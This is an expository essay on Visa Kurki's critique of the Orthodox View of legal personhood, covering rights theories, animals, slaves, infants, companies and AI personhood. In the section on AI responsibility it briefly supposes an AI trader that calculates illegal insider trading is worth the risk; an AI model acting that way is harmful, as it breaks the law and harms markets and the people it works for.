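# Visa Kurki's critique of the Orthodox View of legal personhood

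## What is the Orthodox View of legal personhood?

Legal personhood, or legal personality, is the legal status that human beings and companies have and that tables, cars and (in nearly every legal system) dogs lack. Most lawyers define a legal person as anything that holds legal rights and duties, or has the capacity to hold them. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, named this definition the Orthodox View in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), and argued that it cannot be reconciled with both modern theories of rights and lawyers' own beliefs about who is a person. He proposed replacing it with the Bundle Theory, according to which legal personhood is a cluster of separable legal positions and comes in degrees.

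In *Legal Personhood*, a shorter 2023 book restating the argument, Kurki separates the questions of what it means to be a legal person, which entities are legal persons, which can be, and which should be. Public disputes over chimpanzees or AI systems are mostly about the last question. Kurki mainly wants to settle the first, since two people can agree that chimpanzees deserve legal personhood and still disagree about what a court would be giving them. The 2019 book deals with what the status is and, as Raffael Fasel points out in the 2021 review *Shaving Ockham*, with who can have it, but gives much less space to who should have it.

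There is little dispute about who has legal personhood today. Western legal systems recognise natural persons, meaning born human beings, and artificial persons, such as companies and states. Among human beings, Kurki distinguishes active legal persons, who run their own legal affairs and answer for their conduct, from passive ones, such as infants, who need someone else to administer their rights.

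The phrase "legal person" has other uses. Some theorists of criminal law ask what the law presupposes about the people subject to it, for instance that they are rational agents. Followers of Michel Foucault ask how legal practices turn people into subjects of a certain kind. Kurki sets both inquiries aside and examines the classification that lawyers use when they say that a company is a legal person and a dog is not.

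### Five versions of the definition

The Orthodox View is a family of definitions, and the 2019 book distinguishes five. As Folková (2024) sets them out in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, they make some entity X a legal person when:

1. X holds at least one legal right or bears at least one legal duty (Rights-or-Duties);
2. X holds at least one legal right and bears at least one legal duty (Rights-and-Duties);
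3. X has the capacity to hold rights or bear duties, whether or not it has any at the moment (Capacity-for-Rights);
4. X has the capacity to take part in legal relations (Capacity-for-Legal-Relations);
5. X is itself a set of legal norms, which lawyers personify (the view of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen).

The difference between "or" and "and" was decisive in a 2014 case. A New York appellate court refused to extend the rights of human beings to chimpanzees, reasoning that lawyers had always defined legal personhood by rights and duties together, and that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Kurki reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, which had brought the case, replied that many of the scholars the court cited hold the Rights-or-Duties View. Under that view, a chimpanzee might qualify as a legal person even though it cannot bear duties.

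The Capacity-for-Rights View dominates in civil-law countries, whose private law descends from the continental codes. On this view, one must be a legal person before one can acquire rights. For example, article 15 of the Czech Parliament's *Civil Code* (2012) defines legal personality as "the capacity to have rights and duties within the legal order". (Folková files the article under the Capacity-for-Legal-Relations View, but its wording fits the Capacity-for-Rights View better.) Under article 17, only persons may have rights, and if someone tries to give a right to anything else, the right goes to the person it properly belongs to. Money left to a cat in a will, for instance, would presumably go to a human being.

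The same article 15 distinguishes legal personality from what the English translation calls "legal capacity", the ability to acquire rights and take on duties by one's own legal acts. A Czech infant has legal personality from birth but normally gains full legal capacity only at eighteen. The English term is ambiguous, because writers on civil law often use "legal capacity" for the status that even a newborn has, while in disability law it often means the power to make one's own decisions. To avoid this ambiguity, Kurki speaks of passive and active legal personhood instead, terms inspired by the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick.

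The legislature wrote the orthodox definition into its code, but article 19 is hard to reconcile with it. The article says that every individual has innate natural rights and "therefore is considered to be a person". This makes the status of person follow from having rights, which reverses the order that the Capacity-for-Rights View requires. The drafters may have had in mind moral rights that the law merely acknowledges, in which case there is no conflict.

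Gindis (2016) presents an example of the Capacity-for-Legal-Relations View in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, drawing on the old meaning of "person" as a mask worn on stage. On this view, a legal person is anything that can attract legal relations, whether or not it is human, rational or responsible. Kurki thinks this version is untenable and drops it from the main list in his 2023 book.

Four of the five versions of the Orthodox View define a legal person as someone or something that has, or could have, rights and duties. Kelsen's version defines the person as the rights and duties themselves. A shopkeeper, for example, has debts to suppliers and claims against customers. For Kelsen, the human being who runs the shop belongs to biology and the realm of what is, while the legal person consists of those debts and claims and belongs to the realm of what ought to be. *Ontology of Legal Personhood*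 (Banaś, 2025) credits Kurki with noticing that lawyers switch between using "legal person" for the holder of rights and duties and using it for the bundle held. Kurki keeps the term for the holder. He calls the bundle a legal platform when it is named, integrated and separate from other bundles, as the rights and duties of a one-person company are.

### Persons, things and nothing else

The definition is part of a larger view that Kurki calls the Orthodox Inventory, in which everything is either a person or a thing. Persons hold rights and duties, or can hold them, and everything else is a thing. Lawyers sum up the claim that the division is exhaustive as *tertium non datur* ("there is no third"). In a 2015 ruling on another chimpanzee case, the New York judge Justice Jaffe wrote that for the purpose of establishing rights there is no "in-between" position of personhood. *How Should the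 Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes her with approval and traces the division back to ancient Rome.

Kurki thinks it is most likely a mistake to trace the Orthodox View's division between persons and things to the Roman jurist Gaius, as is usually done. Gaius did arrange his textbook, the *Institutes* (about 160 AD), under the headings of persons, things and actions. But in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017), Kurki argues that Gaius was organising legal rules for students rather than sorting the contents of the world. The law of persons covered the different statuses a human being could have: free or slave, Roman or foreigner, under the power of a head of family or not. Gaius never denies that slaves are persons, and he discusses them under both persons and things, which suggests that the headings were not meant to exclude one another.

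Kurki places the real beginning of the Orthodox View in the sixteenth century. The French humanist Hugues Doneau gave *persona* a technical sense, reserving it for individuals with a recognised standing regarding freedom, citizenship and family. The German jurist Hermann Vultejus then distinguished *homo*, a human being, from *persona*, a human being with civil standing, and seems to have been the first to claim that slaves were not persons. In the next century, Hugo Grotius described law as holding between persons and extending over things. Leibniz treated persons as the subjects of rights and things as their objects, though he allowed exceptions, such as bequeathing a bridle to a horse.

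Philosophers then gave the division between persons and things greater importance. Kant held that persons have dignity and things have a price. Hegel took persons to have a capacity for rights, *Rechtsfähigkeit*, and counted everything external to a person's freedom as a thing, including animals. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny brought the idea into legal doctrine by equating legal personality with *Rechtsfähigkeit*. The English legal philosopher John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, introduced the continental scheme into English in the lectures he began at University College London in 1829. He departed from it by using "person" to mean a human being, and so counted slaves as persons.

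The double listing of slaves is good evidence against the strict reading of Gaius. It doesn't show that the division is a bad one, since a classification invented by Renaissance professors could still be right. But the history does remove the argument for keeping the Orthodox Inventory on grounds of age, because the Inventory is a product of early modern system-building and Roman law managed without it.

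Kurki's 2017 article also criticizes the scheme's category of "thing". If a legal thing is whatever is not a legal person, then quarks and numbers are legal things just as cars and cows are, and a lawyer can infer almost nothing from the label about which rules apply. He prefers to use "thing" for what someone can own. Persons and things then no longer cover everything, because the law has sometimes treated people as neither. An outlaw, for example, lost the legal protections of a person without becoming anyone's property. The German legislature also strained the scheme in 1990, when it declared that animals are not things but did not make them persons. The rules on things still govern animals unless some other provision applies.

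### What it is to hold a right

Defining persons by their rights is only as clear as the notion of a right. Like most English-speaking theorists, Kurki starts from the work of the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, who showed in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several different legal positions.

Anyone who holds the Orthodox View has to say whether a liberty is enough to make its holder a person or whether it takes a claim-right. Suppose Jane can see her neighbour's garden from her house. She has a right to look at it, in the sense that she does no legal wrong by looking, but the neighbour has no duty to preserve her view and may put up a tall fence. Hohfeld called this kind of right a privilege, though the usual word now is liberty. A claim-right always comes with a duty on someone else. If the neighbour had promised Jane in a binding contract to keep the view open, she would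 have a claim-right and the fence would breach the neighbour's duty. Many theorists regard claim-rights as the central case, and some would keep the word "right" for them alone.

The will theory and the interest theory give different accounts of who holds the claim-right when somebody is under a duty, though they agree about an ordinary debt. Suppose Maria owes Ali money. According to the will theory, Ali has a right because he controls Maria's duty and can either demand payment or let her off. According to the interest theory, he has a right because Maria's duty serves his interests, since money is generally good for people. Under Kurki's own definition of the interest theory in the 2019 book, what matters is whether performance of the duty *typically* serves the holder's interests, so Ali keeps his right even if he would only spend this particular payment on drink.

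The interest and will theories differ on whether beings that lack the ability to choose can have rights. If a law forbids people to inflict needless pain on dogs, an interest theorist can readily say that it gives dogs a claim-right, because dogs have an interest in not suffering. But a dog cannot waive the duty or go to court over it, so many will theorists conclude that dogs cannot have rights at all.

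Many writers on legal personhood hold what Kurki calls the Anything-Goes View, that the law can make virtually anything a legal person. But a will theorist who holds the Orthodox View must seemingly also deny that a dog could ever be a legal person. These positions conflict partly because philosophers and lawyers tend to understand "capacity for rights" in two different senses.

A philosopher is likely to take "capacity for rights" to mean being the kind of being that could hold rights. Kurki calls this the conceptual capacity for rights. It depends on what the being is like and on which theory of rights is true, so legislation cannot grant or remove it. Lawyers use "capacity for rights" to mean a status that a legal system confers, by which it treats someone as a potential right-holder. An enslaved adult in the antebellum United States had the conceptual capacity under both the interest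 and will theories of rights, since she had interests and could make choices. On the Capacity-for-Rights View, however, she lacked the legal status and so could not, for example, make an enforceable contract. Article 15 of the Czech code and the Capacity-for-Rights View both refer to this legal status.

### The view in current writing

The definition remains in use despite Kurki's 2019 book. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, introduces legal persons as "entities capable of holding rights and duties before the law" and cites the book in the same paragraph. Chesterman may have chosen this only as a convenient working definition before discussing superintelligence, without having weighed and rejected Kurki's objections. Alexander and colleagues also assume that most legal systems divide subjects, who hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. At Charles University in Prague,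 law students learn to explain legal personality as a prerequisite for rights and duties.

Graboń (2024) writes in *Do We Have an Alternative to the Criterialist View of Personhood?* that, given the standard image of law as made up of persons and things, asking who can hold rights is essentially the same as asking what legal personhood is. Anyone who accepts this and also thinks that a law against cruelty gives dogs a right will have trouble explaining why a dog is not already a legal person.

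## Why does Kurki say the view contradicts what lawyers believe?

Kurki tests the Orthodox View as one would test any definition, by checking whether it picks out the right things. For this he needs beliefs about who is a legal person that lawyers already hold, whatever definition they favour. He calls them extensional beliefs, because the extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. Fasel lists five from the 2019 book:

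1. Every living, sentient human being who has been born is a legal person.
2. Foetuses and nonhuman animals are not.
3. Slaves lacked legal personhood.
4. Infants and people with severe mental disabilities have a different kind of legal personhood from adults of sound mind.
5. Corporations and some other artificial entities count as legal persons too.

Kurki reports these beliefs as ones lawyers hold, and does not defend the laws behind them. Someone can say that slaves were not legal persons under slave law and still think that slave law was monstrous.

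### Three claims that cannot all be true

The discrepancy problem is Kurki's name for a conflict between three claims:

- A legal person is whatever holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties (the Orthodox View).
- One holds a claim-right when someone else's duty serves one's interests (the interest theory), or when one controls that duty (the will theory).
- The extensional beliefs are true.

Any two of these claims are compatible. Deriving a contradiction from all three also requires knowing which duties a legal system imposes and whom they benefit.

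The table below applies the simplest version of the Orthodox View, under which anything that holds at least one claim-right is a legal person. It omits duties for now.

| | What lawyers believe | Rights on the interest theory? | Rights on the will theory? | Where the belief fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | Persons | Yes | No | Will theory |
| Foetuses | Not persons | Yes, if they have interests | No | Interest theory |
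| Animals | Not persons | Yes | No, according to many will theorists | Interest theory |
| Antebellum slaves | Not persons | Yes | Yes, in some matters | Both |

Kurki says lawyers generally believe that babies are legal persons and that dogs, foetuses and slaves are not. He argues that the Orthodox View conflicts with these beliefs under both the interest theory and the will theory of rights. The interest theory makes dogs and foetuses legal persons along with babies, while the will theory excludes all three. Slaves are legal persons under either theory.

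### Animals and foetuses

Most jurisdictions have laws against cruelty to animals. The judges in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), the case of a chimpanzee called Tommy, listed New York's, which make it a crime to torture an animal or kill it without justification, to abandon one in a public place, to impound one without feeding it, or to carry animals by rail without periodically letting them out for rest and food. A railway carrying cattle therefore has a duty to let them out, and rest and food are typically good for cattle, so on the interest theory the cattle have a claim-right against the railway. The railway rule could instead be read as protecting the cattle's owner, but that reading is much less plausible for the ban on torture, which binds owners too.

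These are weak rights. Kurki borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Saskia Stucki and classes them as "simple" rather than "fundamental" rights. Their weakness doesn't help the Orthodox View, though, because on the Rights-or-Duties View holding any right is enough to be a legal person.

Kurki's 2017 chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* makes the same argument about foetuses. Most jurists agree that a newborn is a natural person and a foetus is not. But the interest theory implies that foetuses have rights against any forms of abortion the law forbids. Fasel cites the constitutions of Slovakia and Chile as extending certain fundamental rights to foetuses.

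The foetus example is weaker than the animal one because it is unclear whether a foetus that cannot yet feel anything has interests at all, whereas a dog plainly has an interest in not suffering. The belief that foetuses are not persons is also politically contested, especially in the United States, where the states have had much more freedom to decide the legal status of foetuses since the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022.

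### Slaves

Slaves in the antebellum South had some protection from the criminal law. Tushnet (1975) opens *The American Law of Slavery, 1810-1860* with a Mississippi case from about 1820 in which the court held that killing a slave could be murder. The court reasoned that society had taken many rights from slaves, but "it does not follow, that they have been deprived of all their rights". Nearly every Southern state also had laws limiting how masters could treat their slaves. In an 1848 South Carolina case, a master was penalized for not giving his slaves adequate food or clothing. In 1839 the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld a master's conviction for murdering his own slave.

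The last two cases are especially useful to Kurki. A law against killing someone else's slave might exist only to protect the owner's property, but that purpose can't easily explain a law against killing or starving one's own slaves. On the interest theory, the obvious right-holder under such a law is the slave.

Slaves could not sue and could not testify against white people, so abolitionists dismissed the protective laws as unenforceable. Tushnet thinks they dismissed them too quickly, because white witnesses sometimes came forward, and an overseer supplied the evidence in the South Carolina case. On the interest theory, a poorly enforced duty can still give someone a right. On the will theory, slaves had no right here, because they could neither waive the master's duty nor enforce it.

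Kurki uses criminal procedure to show that slaves also had rights on the will theory. A slave could stand trial for a crime and appeal against a conviction, and some of the appeals Tushnet collects succeeded. In Mississippi in 1839, a slave won an appeal because the prosecutor's name was missing from the indictment. In 1847, the Louisiana court refused to admit a confession a slave had made during a beating. The same year, an Alabama court overturned the conviction of a slave who had bitten off part of a white attacker's ear in self-defence.

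Kurki counts the right to appeal as a right under the will theory, presumably because someone who appeals chooses to put a court under a duty to hear the case. For a slave to hold this right, the choice must have been the slave's own. A North Carolina court held in 1838 that a master had an obligation to see to his slave's defence, so a will theorist could answer that the master often controlled the choice.

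Slaves' liability to punishment is a problem for the Orthodox View even without a theory of rights. If the state can punish someone for stealing, that person has a legal duty not to steal, and on the Rights-or-Duties View one duty is enough to make someone a legal person. Requiring both rights and duties doesn't solve the problem if slaves had some of each.

The belief that slaves were not legal persons is the less certain part of this example. The Mississippi court regarded slaves as chattels in some respects and men in others. An 1843 Louisiana opinion includes the remark that slaves "were considered as persons", with all the rights of citizens that legislation had not expressly removed. Kurki himself describes slaves as non-persons for most purposes but persons for the purpose of criminal liability, which is more accurate than the unqualified statement on his list. This description also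 fits poorly with the Orthodox View, because if one right or duty is enough to make someone a legal person, nobody can be a person for some purposes and not for others.

### Infants and the case of Tommy

Requiring legal persons to have duties as well as rights would exclude animals and foetuses. A chimpanzee, for example, has no legal duties, whichever theory of rights is correct. But the requirement would seem to exclude infants too, since they are not legally responsible for their conduct either. Kurki calls this conclusion unpalatable, and the judges in Tommy's case had to find a way to avoid it.

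Tommy was a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville, New York. The Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court reviews whether someone's detention is lawful. The New York statute makes this procedure available to a "person". The judges consulted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defined a person as a human being or an entity that the law recognises as having a human being's rights and duties. They connected this definition with the idea of a social contract, in which society grants rights in exchange for its members accepting responsibilities. They concluded that a chimpanzee cannot take part in such an exchange, and that it would therefore be inappropriate to give one the right to liberty.

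A baby cannot take part in it either. In a footnote, the judges granted that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but replied that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". This counts infants as persons only by changing the test from whether an individual meets the conditions of the Rights-and-Duties View to whether the individual belongs to a species whose members can generally bear duties. Someone could defend that rule, but then the baby is a person because it is human, and its lack of duties no longer matters.

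Judge Fahey made much the same objection in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2018), in which the New York Court of Appeals declined to hear a later appeal on behalf of Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Fahey agreed with that outcome but wrote separately to criticise the lower courts' reasoning. He pointed out that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties, yet no one would object to a habeas petition on behalf of a small child or a parent with dementia. In his view, the lower court refused to treat chimpanzees as persons only because they are not human. Steven Wise, who had represented Tommy in the 2014 appeal, was harsher about that earlier ruling, calling its grounds "unprecedented" in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*.

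Another way to count infants as legal persons is to say that they do bear duties, which guardians perform for them. A child who inherits a house may owe tax on it, for example, and a guardian pays. This is reasonable for infants, but it weakens the case against Tommy, since a trustee could presumably pay a chimpanzee's taxes too. This argument about duties doesn't depend on choosing between the interest and will theories.

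### Does "capacity" rescue the view?

The Capacity-for-Rights View looks more plausible because its list of persons seems to match what lawyers expect. Newborns have the legal status it requires, but dogs do not and slaves did not.

But the view also makes legal personhood a precondition for rights, so a dog cannot have a right under the cruelty laws without being a legal person. A defender could reply that the legislature implicitly gave dogs the capacity for rights when it passed those laws. But then granting any right would also grant the capacity, and the dog would be a legal person after all. Reading "capacity" in the philosopher's sense doesn't help either, since dogs also have that capacity on the interest theory, while a newborn seems not to have it yet on the will theory.

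Kurki thinks the trouble comes from the idea's origins in private law, which deals with contracts, property and compensation for wrongs. People acquire rights in these areas largely through what they do and what happens to them, such as buying a house or suffering an injury. It makes sense here to ask beforehand who is eligible, because a seller needs to know whether the buyer can legally own a house.

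Criminal law works differently. A legislature that wants to protect some group from violence can make it a crime to hit or kill its members, and on the interest theory they then have rights against being hit and killed. The legislature doesn't first need to declare that they "can hold rights within criminal law", and such a declaration would add nothing. Kurki's complaint is only about a bare capacity for rights, and he accepts that other declarations do add something, such as one that gives the group standing in court or the status of crime victims.

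The argument about battery depends mainly on the interest theory. Kurki notes that a criminal ban can also create rights on the will theory, but only if the protected person has the power to waive the protection. A will theorist could therefore insist that the legislature must grant something beyond the ban, but this would be a specific power of waiver rather than a general capacity for rights.

Kurki also gives an example that works on either theory. Suppose Solveig can make contracts and own property, but anyone may hit or kill her without legal consequences. She has the capacity for rights in the private lawyer's sense, so she is a legal person on the Capacity-for-Rights View. Kurki finds it "at least somewhat strange" to call her one. He concludes that legal personhood involves both being able to acquire certain rights and actually having others, such as protection from violence.

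This example's force against the Orthodox View is debatable. A defender of the view can say that Solveig is a legal person whom the law treats appallingly, since on that view calling someone a legal person tells us very little about how the law treats them. I suspect most people would hesitate over whether Solveig is a legal person, but hesitation is weaker evidence than a contradiction, and Kurki words his conclusion accordingly.

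### Three ways out

To keep the Orthodox View, a defender has to give up something else, such as the claim that animals have rights just because humans have duties that benefit them. Fasel notes that lawyers in continental Europe do not commonly accept this claim. The judges in Tommy's case reasoned similarly when they called New York's cruelty laws "protections" and rejected a "rights paradigm" for animals.

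Whether the Orthodox View can be defended here depends on the reason for denying that animals have these rights. According to Kurki's 2017 article, the Nonhuman Rights Project argues that animals cannot currently hold rights because they are legal things. This would be circular as a defence of the Orthodox View, which defines a thing as whatever lacks rights and duties or the capacity for them. A better reason is that people owe these duties to the public, and animals merely benefit. But the state also prosecutes people who hit babies, and few lawyers would infer that babies have no right against being hit.

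The defender could point out that a baby's guardian can go to court on the baby's behalf, while usually nobody can do so for a dog. This is probably the most promising version of the reply. It revises the will theory so that control by a representative counts as control by the right-holder, and it gives the expected answers about infants and most animals. But it also implies, awkwardly, that dogs would become legal persons as soon as a legislature allowed a charity to sue on their behalf over a single rule about kennels.

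Another option is to accept that animals are already legal persons, and that foetuses are too where the law protects them. This position is consistent, and a good enough definition can sometimes justify revising our beliefs about cases.

If the cruelty laws had already made Tommy a person, as the Orthodox View implies, he would seem to qualify for habeas corpus without further argument. A judge could avoid this by giving "person" a narrower meaning in the habeas statute, but then the Orthodox View would no longer define the word that the parties were arguing about. Courts show no sign of accepting the wider meaning. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* describes a January 2025 case in which the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously that five elephants in a zoo were not persons. Fahey proposed asking whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty instead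 of whether it fits the definition of a person. Someone who accepts that animals are persons in the thin sense could agree, but the definition would then be nearly irrelevant to the dispute.

In *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021) argue that Kurki's selection of beliefs is less value-neutral than he claims, and that a theory of legal personhood need not fit grossly immoral beliefs, even ones that were once widely accepted. The second objection applies most clearly to the belief about slaves.

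Kurki has a fair reply to part of this, which is that a historian who says slaves were not legal persons is describing a wrong, and a theory that could not describe that wrong would be worse for it. Still, the court records give Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu some support, because Southern judges treated slaves as persons in some matters and as property in others. Anyone who sums up that record as "not persons" has to judge which matters count most.

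Without the belief about slaves, Kurki loses the one example that causes trouble for both the interest theory and the will theory, so the discrepancy problem is weaker. But an interest theorist still has to explain why animals are not persons, and a will theorist still has to explain why infants are.

Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu also doubt that there is a clear mismatch between right-holders and legal persons. To establish one, they argue, Kurki has to rely on contestable values and readings of the law. For example, whether an abortion restriction gives the foetus a right depends on whether foetuses have interests, and on whether the restriction serves those interests or something else, such as the pregnant woman's health. The ban on torturing animals leaves much less room for such doubts, since it is hard to say whom it protects if not the animals.

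## What does the view leave unexplained about infants, companies and robots?

Most versions of the Orthodox View correctly count a newborn baby, her mother and the firm her mother works for as legal persons. Kurki's second complaint is that they explain very little else about them, because the label "legal person" covers beings whose legal positions have little in common. He agrees that a theory should be simple, but not at the cost of explaining less.

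### Infants and adults

Kurki compares a baby called Mari with Solveig, an adult who in this example has the ordinary protections of the law. Both are legal persons. The law protects Mari's life, liberty and body, and it doesn't allow anyone to own her. She can own property, and a representative can make contracts in her name. If someone injures her, her representative can sue for compensation, and in a serious case she also counts as the victim of a crime. Passive legal personhood consists of positions like these, which a baby can have because they require nothing of her.

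Solveig has the same protections and also manages her own affairs. She decides which contracts to make and whether to sue, and she is liable if she breaks a contract or damages someone's property. This is active legal personhood, which requires some understanding of what a contract or a debt is.

Children move from Mari's position to Solveig's in steps. Kurki's example is the Finnish law on religious affiliation. Until a child is twelve, the child's custodians decide which religious community the child belongs to. From twelve, they need the child's written consent to change it, so the child has a veto. From fifteen, the child can join or leave a community personally, but needs the custodians' written consent until adulthood.

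On the Orthodox View, the child is a legal person from birth, and the steps between birth and eighteen make no difference to that status. A civil lawyer could fairly reply that the definition was never meant to explain those steps. The Czech code, for example, has a second concept, legal capacity, for what people can do by their own acts. A definition of "mammal" can likewise be correct without explaining how a kitten differs from a cat. So the comparison of Mari and Solveig gives no reason by itself to reject the Orthodox View, though it does show that a lawyer needs more than the view's definition to work out what either of them may do.

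Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must replace guardians who decide what is best for a disabled adult with helpers whose support the adult can refuse. Kurki can describe this change as extending active legal personhood. On the Orthodox View, the adult was already a legal person under the guardian, and the reform does not change that status.

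### Wives and outlaws

Partial statuses are harder for the Orthodox View, because the second concept doesn't cover all of them. Under coverture, an English common law doctrine, much of a married woman's legal status merged into her husband's. The historian Joanne Bailey, whom Kurki cites, calls the idea that the couple were one person a legal fiction. A husband took his wife's movable goods outright, managed her land and collected the rents, but he could not dispose of the land without her consent.

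A will theorist can easily count that veto as a right. On the Rights-or-Duties View, a wife was therefore a legal person throughout, and the reforms that later let women own and manage property could not have made her more of one. Kurki thinks this misses the fact that women gradually gained the positions that make up legal personhood. A defender of the Capacity-for-Rights View could say that wives lacked some capacities, such as the capacity to own movable goods, and acquired them one by one. That describes what happened well, but a list of capacities that people can gain separately is already close to Kurki's own theory.

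In medieval England and Sweden, outlawry meant banishment and the loss of one's rights. If an outlaw had no rights or duties left, the Orthodox View correctly implies that he was not a legal person. But the Orthodox Inventory also classifies him as a thing, like a cow, although nobody could legally own him. A slave was in nearly the opposite position, since he had an owner and yet a court could punish him for a crime. Calling both men "non-persons" obscures the main difference between their situations. Kurki treats freedom from being owned as one of the positions that make up legal personhood, so he can say that the outlaw kept this one after losing the others.

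### Jane Smith and Jane Smith, Inc.

The trouble with companies starts because lawyers use "legal person" both for a holder of rights and duties and for the rights and duties it holds. The holder may be an organised group of people, with members, managers and ways of making decisions, to which the law has given a status. But a corporation can set up a subsidiary to hold some assets without forming a new group of people. In that case the law creates only a new set of rights and duties.

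Kurki calls a set of the second kind a "legal platform" to distinguish it from the first. Everyone has at least one platform, and Jane Smith's is called "Jane Smith". Suppose she opens a bakery and founds a one-person company, Jane Smith, Inc., to protect her savings from the bakery's debts. She can now sign contracts under either name. If she borrows in the company's name to buy an oven and the bakery fails, the bank can claim the oven but normally not her house. The flour supplier may lose money too, because a company bankrupted by the loan can't pay its other bills.

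The separation may hold in one direction only, since Jane's personal creditors can typically reach the company because it belongs to her. She can also sell Jane Smith, Inc. to a buyer, who will then trade under that name, but she cannot sell "Jane Smith".

On the Orthodox View, Jane and her one-person company are two legal persons, since each has rights and duties attached to it. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of his 2019 book, Kurki counts only one, Jane, who uses two platforms. This is a problem for him because he criticises the Orthodox View for contradicting lawyers' beliefs, and lawyers surely believe that a one-person company is a legal person. His best answer is that this belief is true if it refers to the platform, but not if it refers to a holder distinct from Jane. But a defender of the Orthodox View could then reinterpret beliefs that conflict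 with that view in the same way.

Kelsen's version of the Orthodox View, which identifies the person with the rights and duties, works well for Jane Smith, Inc., because a list of the company's assets, debts and powers describes it completely. Kurki agrees that a platform consists only of the legal positions in it. But Kelsen said the same about human beings, and a set of rights can't go hungry or be confined. People who want a chimpanzee to become a legal person want the law to help the animal, which isn't part of the person as Kelsen defines it.

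Some philosophical disputes about companies also look less serious once the two senses are separated. John Searle says that founding a company creates a powerful object "out of thin air", without turning any existing thing into a company. Frank Hindriks replies that the members themselves count as the organisation. Kurki thinks Searle is describing platforms, while Hindriks is describing the groups that hold them.

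### Who holds a company's rights?

Kurki does regard a company with many members as a legal person, distinct from its owners, provided the group can hold claim-rights of its own. His argument in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* draws on the philosopher Raimo Tuomela and starts with a woman who hires a group of friends to do a job. She owes the fee to the group rather than to any one friend, because the friends may not yet have decided what to do with it. They could share it out, spend it on their project or give it to charity. The group's interests depend on those of its members, who joined because they found the project meaningful, but Kurki argues that the group's interests are more than a collection of individual ones. One member also cannot normally end the arrangement alone, whereas Jane could close her bakery.

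The example shows that no single friend holds the right to the fee, but not quite that the group does, because the friends might hold it jointly. Banaś describes a family of theories, popular in the nineteenth century, on which a company is just an association of individuals whose interests it serves. A supporter of these theories would probably say that the friends hold the right jointly. The Orthodox View can't settle the question, because it makes whoever holds the rights a legal person, and we have to work out who that is before we can apply it.

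Kurki also uses platforms to explain the case of an infant who inherits a house and seems to owe tax on it. He denies that the duty is the infant's, because nobody expects the infant to do anything. He distinguishes the infant, the infant's platform (which includes the house and the tax) and the guardian who administers the platform. The guardian bears the duty to pay, and the duty passes to any new guardian who takes over.

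A tax lawyer still has some reason to call the debt the infant's, since it is paid from the infant's property. But the New York judges who ruled against the chimpanzee Tommy had in mind being answerable for one's conduct, which is different from having property that someone must use to pay a bill.

### The Robot Welfare Act

In Kurki's main hypothetical about robots, people come to think that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act that forbids some especially gratuitous acts of cruelty to them. If the robots have what Kurki calls ultimate value, meaning roughly that how things go for them matters for its own sake, then they now have rights on the interest theory, which makes them legal persons on the Rights-or-Duties View. Yet their owners can still sell them or switch them off. Kurki would not call the robots legal persons until nobody could own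 them and they had much wider protection, for instance if trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

The robot example adds little to the animal case as an argument against the Orthodox View. It may even be weaker, because lawyers have no settled beliefs about robots that feel pain, and a defender could accept that the Act makes them persons. But the example does show how little anyone would learn from calling them "legal persons", since the term would cover both a robot whose owner may not torture it and a robot that nobody may own.

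A real statute raises a similar problem. In Virginia, a delivery robot on a pavement has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel concludes that the legislature has given robots rights. Kurki doubts this because the state's code also speaks of the rights of bicycles. Following Kelsen, he suggests that such wording may be shorthand for applying the same rules to a second case. Even if the robots do have rights, they lack nearly everything else that legal persons have. For example, if a driver crushed one, the compensation would presumably go to its owner.

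### Three reasons to make an AI a person

Proposals to make AI systems legal persons have different aims, and Kurki sorts them into three contexts. One of these, the ultimate-value context, concerns whether an AI deserves protection for its own sake. The relevant legal positions are mostly passive, such as protection from destruction. Only an AI of ultimate value could have a purely passive status like an infant's.

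In the responsibility context, people want someone to answer for harm. Kurki imagines an AI that trades in shares and calculates that illegal insider trading would be profitable despite the risk of getting caught. A fine might deter it, but only if it can own money. The threat of being disabled might deter it even if it owned nothing and didn't care about itself, because a disabled system can't reach its goals. An AI could therefore have duties but almost no rights.

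The commercial context concerns AI systems that buy, sell and make contracts. Writers usually distinguish between treating an AI as a tool, as a representative and as a legal person. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* replaces this scheme with two questions: how separate are the assets and debts that the AI manages from its owner's, and how far can it act without someone else's approval? The table applies these questions to a bank's trading system, assuming that an AI can have rights on the will theory.

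| Arrangement | Whose assets and debts? | Can the bank undo a trade? | Legal person on the Orthodox View? | On Kurki's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The bank's | No, the trade counts as the bank's own | No | No |
| Representative | Usually the bank's | Sometimes, if the AI exceeded its authority | Only if the AI itself can be liable | No |
| Manager of a company the bank owns | The company's | Depends on the company's rules | Yes | No |
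| Manager of a company nobody owns | The company's | No | Yes | Yes |

The two views disagree about the AI that manages the bank's subsidiary. It can decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, which is a right on the will theory, and its duties are distinct from the bank's. Kurki still regards the subsidiary as an extension of the bank, because the bank can end the arrangement at any time. He compares the arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with but could take back at will, and which did not make the slave free.

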